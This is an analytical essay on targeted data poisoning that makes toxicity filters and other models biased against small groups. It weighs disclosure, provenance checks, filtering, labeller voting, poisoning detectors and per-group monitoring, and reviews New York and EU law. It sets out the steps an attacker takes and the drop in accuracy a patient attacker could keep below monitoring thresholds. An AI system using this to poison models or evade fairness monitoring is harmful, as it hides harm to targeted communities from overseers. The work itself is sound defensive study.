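If each attack had a 50% chance of being discovered, five attacks would all stay hidden only 3% of the time, so the lack of reported attacks would be strong evidence that they are rare. If the chance were 2%, even 100 attacks would all stay hidden 13% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance, but there are good reasons to think it is low for a quiet attack on one group.

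*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that developers can't check the quality of an enormous training corpus, and that poisoned text is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. A toxicity filter that over-flags comments about Buddhists could have learned to do so from an attacker, from careless raters or from the way people write online. The 2018 audits found serious bias that could be explained without an attacker, so people would probably suspect the usual causes first if they found a new disparity.

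Outsiders can't investigate much further. Reuel and colleagues found that only 8% of developers' reports included any information about the workers who label data and moderate content. Readers of the other reports couldn't tell whether the developer had used hired labellers, who could easily poison a model.

Companies also rarely report incidents themselves. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, the company involved had reported 33 (1.7%). The databases otherwise rely on media coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies and harms that journalists can see. Tay made the news within hours because it posted its insults in public, whereas journalists would find almost no evidence of a filter hiding a few thousand more comments from a small religious community.

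As in the chest X-ray experiment, the company would need the group's earlier results to notice the change. Few companies publish such results, though they may keep better records in private. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

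## Safeguards and what they cost

An attacker who wants to make a model more biased has to learn where it is weak, get bad examples into its training data and keep the developer from noticing the result. There are safeguards against each step, but most also hinder outside auditors or the people they are meant to protect.

### Withholding the details

Huang and colleagues, who built the question-writing tool ProbeLLM, acknowledge that others could misuse it to find exploitable behaviour. They recommend using such tools only in authorised evaluations and publishing summaries of failures instead of the most dangerous prompts. They also advise redacting sensitive material that the tool collects from the web and having people review the results.

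This advice suits group bias less well than it suits attacks that depend on a prompt's exact wording. An attacker who reads a summary such as "the filter misses coded insults about disabled people" learns which group the model handles badly, which is the information He and colleagues worried about. The summary leaves out the test sentences, which an outside auditor needs to check the claim. Publishing only summaries would therefore hinder auditors more than attackers.

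It wouldn't delay an attacker for long either. ProbeLLM writes and checks a question for less than ten cents, so a thousand replacements would cost under $100. Huang and colleagues also don't specify who would authorise an evaluation. If the developer had that power, it could turn away anyone whose findings might embarrass it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, warn that depending on a model's owner for permission can undermine researchers' independence. Human review is easier to defend because it catches misleading clusters before anyone acts on them.

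The attack experiments suggest withholding clusters based on a private model's internal vectors, which would help a poisoner more than a table of error rates would. The interference scores from He and colleagues' tool might also be more useful to a poisoner than error rates. Outside auditors seldom have either the clusters or the scores, so they would lose little if developers kept both private.

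### Telling the developer first

In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the developer an agreed time to fix it, and then publishes. Security researchers have worked this way for about 30 years. The companies in the Gender Shades audit likewise received their results about two months before the public. Researchers at Google waited the usual 90 days before publishing a way to extract training data from ChatGPT.

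Cattell and colleagues explain why this procedure is poorly suited to bias. One demonstration is usually enough to prove a software flaw, but everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so one wrongly flagged comment proves very little. The reporter needs a fair sample, the developer can object that it is skewed, and often only the developer has the data to settle the matter. Users of a hosted model can't see which version they are using, so after an update nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem.

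Their proposed procedure has five steps.

1. The developer publishes a *model card*, a document that states what the system is for and what its known limits are.
2. The reporter submits inputs and outputs, and explains how they contradict the card.
3. The developer checks whether the examples support the report and whether the flaw is within the card's scope.
4. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data without showing it to the reporter.
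5. The developer keeps the examples from accepted reports and reruns them on later versions, because a repaired flaw can come back.

The first step is the weak point, because a flaw counts only if it contradicts something the developer has promised. A company that promises images "free of demographic bias" can be held to that promise. Mistral, a French AI company, published only a sparse model card for a base model that other companies were meant to build on, so someone reporting a flaw would have little to cite. Cattell and colleagues would partly fix this by extending the scope to any use that becomes common. They were still planning a pilot in 2024, and their paper has no results on repairs.

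Delay also does more harm with bias than with most software flaws. A filter that hides harmless comments about Buddhists does harm every day to the people who write them, even without an attacker, whereas a security hole usually hurts nobody until someone finds it. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model that an auditor has certified as unbiased but that turns out to be biased against a group the auditor didn't examine. Members of that group need to know so that they can change how they use the model. A researcher could warn them about the effect immediately and hold back only the technical details until the developer has had time to fix the problem.

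### Where a report about bias can go

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Of the four channels run by AI developers, three accepted only reports of vulnerabilities, which in security usually means weaknesses someone can exploit to steal data, tamper with a system or shut it down. Someone who finds that a filter over-flags comments about one religion may not be able to use those channels. The researchers also found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

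Two proposals from 2025 tried to address this. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes, and legal protection for people who test models in good faith. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommended disclosure centres that forward reports by subject, so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report tagged with one of its models.

FLARE-AI puts part of this into practice. Its form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters state early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. They can then send the report to several developers, agencies and incident databases at once. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try prototypes on real flaws, but they haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

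Sending a report to more recipients also tells more people about a weakness before anyone has repaired it. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so their system keeps no copies. They add that large companies will process the reports more easily than small ones, and that any list of reportable flaws reflects somebody's view of how AI should behave.

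*Bias bounties* pay outsiders to find disparities. Twitter ran an early one in 2021 on the program that cropped images in its feed. The winning entry showed that the program favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. But Twitter had already started to abandon automatic cropping, so the contest is weak evidence that a bounty can lead a company to fix a product it depends on. The company running a bounty also chooses which system to test, the rules and the prize. Cattell and colleagues note that the people most affected by a flaw can take part only if organisers invest in including them.

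### Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publishing research increases misuse and when it reduces it. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. It helps defenders if they learn something new from it, a good remedy exists, and the remedy can reach everyone who needs it.

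Publishing a software flaw usually favours defenders, because a patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and installs automatically over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. They argue that misuse of AI is often closer to the lock case, because it exploits social habits such as trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing does less for security in AI than in software, and does net harm in a significant share of cases.

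Weakness on a demographic group doesn't match either pattern.

| Question | Typical software flaw | Weakness on a demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Usually, if they can query the model and the gap is large |
| Can the developer remove it? | Usually completely | Often only in part, and it can return |
| How quickly? | Often in weeks | Within months in face analysis, but still incomplete after years in toxicity filters |
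| Does the repair reach everyone? | Usually, through updates | Yes for a hosted model, no for copies people have downloaded |
| Does it do harm without an attacker? | Usually not | Yes |

The evidence on fixing these failures is mixed. Huang and colleagues retrained two models on failures that ProbeLLM had found. Accuracy on error-prone questions rose as they added up to 150 or 200 examples, which is a small amount of data, and general performance stayed stable. But the questions weren't about demographic groups. Huang and colleagues also found weaknesses that persisted through several generations of GPT and Mistral models. InstructGPT's improvement on violent stories about Muslims was mostly limited to the wording that outsiders had already tested.

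Because bias does harm without an attacker, the comparison has an extra term. Let H be the harm the bias does each month, t the number of months by which publication brings the repair forward, A the harm from an attack, and Δp the amount by which publication raises the chance of one. Publishing reduces total harm if

$$H\,t>\Delta p\,A$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter wrongly hides 1,000 comments a month and that publishing an audit gets it fixed six months sooner. That saves 6,000 comments. If a successful attack would hide another 20,000 before anyone stopped it, publication would do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of a successful attack by more than 30 percentage points. If the developer ignores the audit, publication saves no comments and can only do harm on this measure.

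Δp is probably small for a table of error rates. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. Few people fit that description here. Finding a large gap takes perhaps 50 comments of each kind, while poisoning a model takes access to its training data, so anyone who has managed to poison a model could also find the gap. A ready-made tool that picks out the groups easiest to change is a harder case, because code helps less capable attackers more than a description does.

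Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Even by that test, researchers should publish error rates on named groups.

### What secrecy protects

The framework covers only misuse. It deliberately leaves out other benefits of openness, including holding developers to account, which is a large part of the case for publishing findings about bias. According to Cattell and colleagues, such problems have mostly come to light through journalists, lawsuits and complaints from the people harmed. A developer allowed to keep results secret for security reasons could cite security against all three, and would have a strong incentive to do so.

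Secrecy can also fail because other people can rebuild what was withheld. In 2019 OpenAI held back its largest GPT-2 models because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students built and released their own version, partly to show that withholding the original was futile.

Developers still have legitimate reasons to withhold some things, such as confidential user data or a working attack on a filter they are repairing. A developer with such a reason can say which item it is withholding, which attack the item would help and when it expects to release it. If it can't, outsiders have little reason to believe that security is the motive.

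### Checking sources and filtering the data

A developer can also try to keep bad examples out of the training data. *Provenance checks* record where each item came from and whether it has changed since. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence against attackers who buy expired domains that a public dataset links to. The dataset's makers store a *checksum*, a short number computed from a file, with each link. If the file changes, its checksum no longer matches and the developer discards the file.

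A checksum blocks that attack, but it also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. It doesn't protect against items that were already bad when the dataset's makers first collected them, or against a hired labeller who marks a good comment "toxic". A stricter developer could accept text only from trusted sources. That would probably favour established publishers over the forums and small websites where minority communities write, so the model would learn less about those communities.

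*Filtering* removes items because of what they contain, and its harm to minorities is documented. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined a large web dataset from which Google researchers had removed pages containing any word on a blocklist. This filter excluded about 42% of the documents that were most likely in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English.

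Filtering by source can be more precise. TildeOpen's developers, for example, removed the Pravda network's websites from the model's training data without putting any dialect or community at an obvious disadvantage.

### Limiting what users and labellers can change

Anyone with a Twitter account could influence Tay. Developers can make this kind of attack harder by capping how many examples they accept from one account, waiting before they train on new feedback, or asking several people to label each item.

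Caps raise the number of accounts an attacker needs. The attack on comments about Buddhists changed about 209 labels. With a limit of five per account, the same attack would take 42 accounts, which would stop a lone troll but not an organised group. The cap would also limit a member of a small community who reports the filter's mistakes more often than anyone else.

Voting among labellers works well against a single attacker, though using three labellers per comment triples the labelling work. Suppose one of the three is malicious and the honest two each err on 5% of comments. The majority is wrong only if at least one honest labeller errs, which happens about 10% of the time, so the attacker can no longer decide every label alone.

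But voting can't correct a prejudice that most of the labellers share. If each of three independent labellers gets a comment wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

If three labellers each err independently 30% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 22% of the time, which is better than asking one person. But if 60% of labellers mistake a harmless sentence in African American English for an offensive one, the vote is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. A developer who adopts voting for security therefore needs labellers who know the dialect.

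### Defences that look for poisoned examples

Some defences search the training data for signs of an attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports on an earlier test of three of them against an attack that changed labels to make a model respond to a trigger in an image. Two failed to prevent it. One of these clusters the model's internal vectors and looks for a suspicious cluster, and the other looks for examples unusually far out along the direction in which the vectors vary most. The third, SPECTRE, had moderate to high success. It first estimates what clean data looks like, in a way that a few bad examples can't distort much, and then looks for outliers.

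None of this tested defences against group bias. Examples with a trigger share an artificial mark, but mislabelled comments about a religion share only their subject, which they also share with the correctly labelled ones. A defence that deletes an unusual cluster could therefore delete a small community's genuine text along with the poison.

Jagielski and colleagues tested existing defences against attacks on chosen groups and found that they had clear limits. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can stop such attacks. The reason, roughly, is that a model that serves small groups well has to learn from a few examples that don't follow the general pattern. If an attacker adds a few such examples to the training data, training can't reliably distinguish them from genuine ones.

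Another approach limits the damage without finding the bad examples. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a vote. A bad example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the attacker needs at least

$$a\ge\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

bad examples to change the result. With 100 models that vote 80 to 20, that is 30 examples. The attack on comments about Buddhists changed far more than 30 labels, so the guarantee wouldn't have covered it. Splitting the 314 comments about Buddhists into 100 parts would also leave each model with about three to learn from, and the filter would probably get worse for Buddhists before anyone attacked it.

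Correcting a classifier for bias can make it easier to poison with bad training data. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang and colleagues (2020) found that poisoning reduced accuracy much more in classifiers required to have equal error rates across groups than in ordinary classifiers. This requirement gives a small group as much weight as a large one, so each bad record in the small group has more effect.

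### Checking every group after each retraining

The most direct way to notice an attack on one group is to measure the model's errors on that group after every retraining and compare them with the previous version's. Chan and Tong concede that their attack may go unnoticed only if nobody monitors fairness for the group it targets. The developer should track false positives and false negatives separately, since accuracy can stay the same while one kind of error replaces the other. The test data should also be labelled by people who didn't help label the training data, since an attacker could otherwise corrupt both, as in the chest X-ray experiment.

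How small a change the developer can detect depends on the number of test examples. If a model is about 70% accurate on a group and the developer tests each version on n fresh examples, a drop has to exceed roughly

$$z\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.7\times 0.3}{n}}$$

to stand out from chance, where z is 1.96 for a single comparison at the usual 5% threshold. That gives 12.7 points for 100 examples and 4 points for 1,000. But a developer that checks 50 groups after each of 12 retrainings a year makes 600 comparisons, and would get about 30 false alarms. Correcting for this raises z to about 3.9, and the detectable drops to about 25 and 8 points. Testing both versions on the same comments would help. Monitoring of this kind should catch something like the 82-point loss on comments about Buddhists, but a patient attacker could stay below the threshold for a small group.

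Measuring a model's errors for a group of users can put them at risk, because somebody has to know who belongs to the group. For comments about a religion, the text usually reveals which group is involved. To measure errors for users of that religion, however, the developer has to ask users about their religion, guess it or buy the information, and a list of users by religion or sexuality is dangerous if it leaks.

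Tomar also used census records to test what happens when such labels are incomplete. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed which repair an audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which changed it in 53.8%. So a developer may not need everyone's details to choose a repair. However, Tomar hid the labels only from the training and the repairs and kept them all for the evaluation, so the result doesn't show that a developer without labels would notice that a group was being harmed.

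### Tests that make a biased model look fair

Knowledge of a model's weaknesses can also help someone hide them. In *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023) warn that a malicious party could use findings like theirs to build a shallow bias test that a biased model would pass.

Their own results show how easily this could happen. They started from an existing test in which a model reads a factual sentence and a generalisation about a group, then decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer is always neither. Four models averaged about 95% on the original test. The researchers then used a language model to change words in the generalisations, such as the verb or profession. They kept the versions that at least one of three models got wrong, and checked them by hand. Average accuracy on the new test was 57.5%.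 ALBERT, which wasn't used to select the questions, scored 68.9%, so the difficulty wasn't limited to the models that were.

A company that wanted a good result could use the older test, while an opponent could choose the harder one to make the model look worse. Depending on the model, between 41% and 74% of the errors on the harder test had nothing to do with bias, because the model made the same mistake whichever group the sentence named.

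An auditor's choice of score and wording also affects how biased a model appears. The older test's score was the rate of errors that followed a stereotype minus the rate of errors that went against it. For the model RoBERTa on the harder test, this gave 16.8% − 16.0% = 0.8 points, which looks almost perfectly fair even though the model was wrong about a third of the time. Merlinite, an open chatbot model, gave biased answers to 28.7% of the questions about Black people and drugs when asked whether a statement was true, but to 8.9% when asked whether the statement followed from the first sentence.

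Several measures make this harder. Tomar proposes nine items that every fairness audit should disclose. These would show readers, among other things, how much a published rate varies between ordinary reruns, which repairs the auditor considered and what the results were for people who belong to two groups at once. Auditors can also plant a known disparity and show that their test detects it, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. An independent body could keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but then outsiders can't check the quality of those questions. Baldini and colleagues add that passing any such test doesn't prove a model is unbiased.

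### What the law requires

New York City has one of the best-known regulations of the kind that He and colleagues suggested. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The central figure is the impact ratio:

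$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 40% of White men and 30% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.75. The auditor must calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rules also let the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable figures, but the public then can't see how the tool treats those groups.

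*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audit results from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement of the law. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases.

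Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as originally adopted, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to examine their data for bias. They may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, when strictly necessary to detect and correct that bias. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, and Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents.

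Companies don't have to meet most of these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In its November 2025 draft of the amendment, the European Commission also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data to cover other AI systems and the organisations that use them. That would matter for toxicity filters, which the Act doesn't generally class as high-risk.

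The permission in Article 10 has strict conditions. Developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it to anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions protect the people in the data from a leak, but they also make it hard for an outside auditor to check the developer's figures. A corrected bias may also return when the model is retrained, and a developer that has deleted the data can't use it to test the new version.
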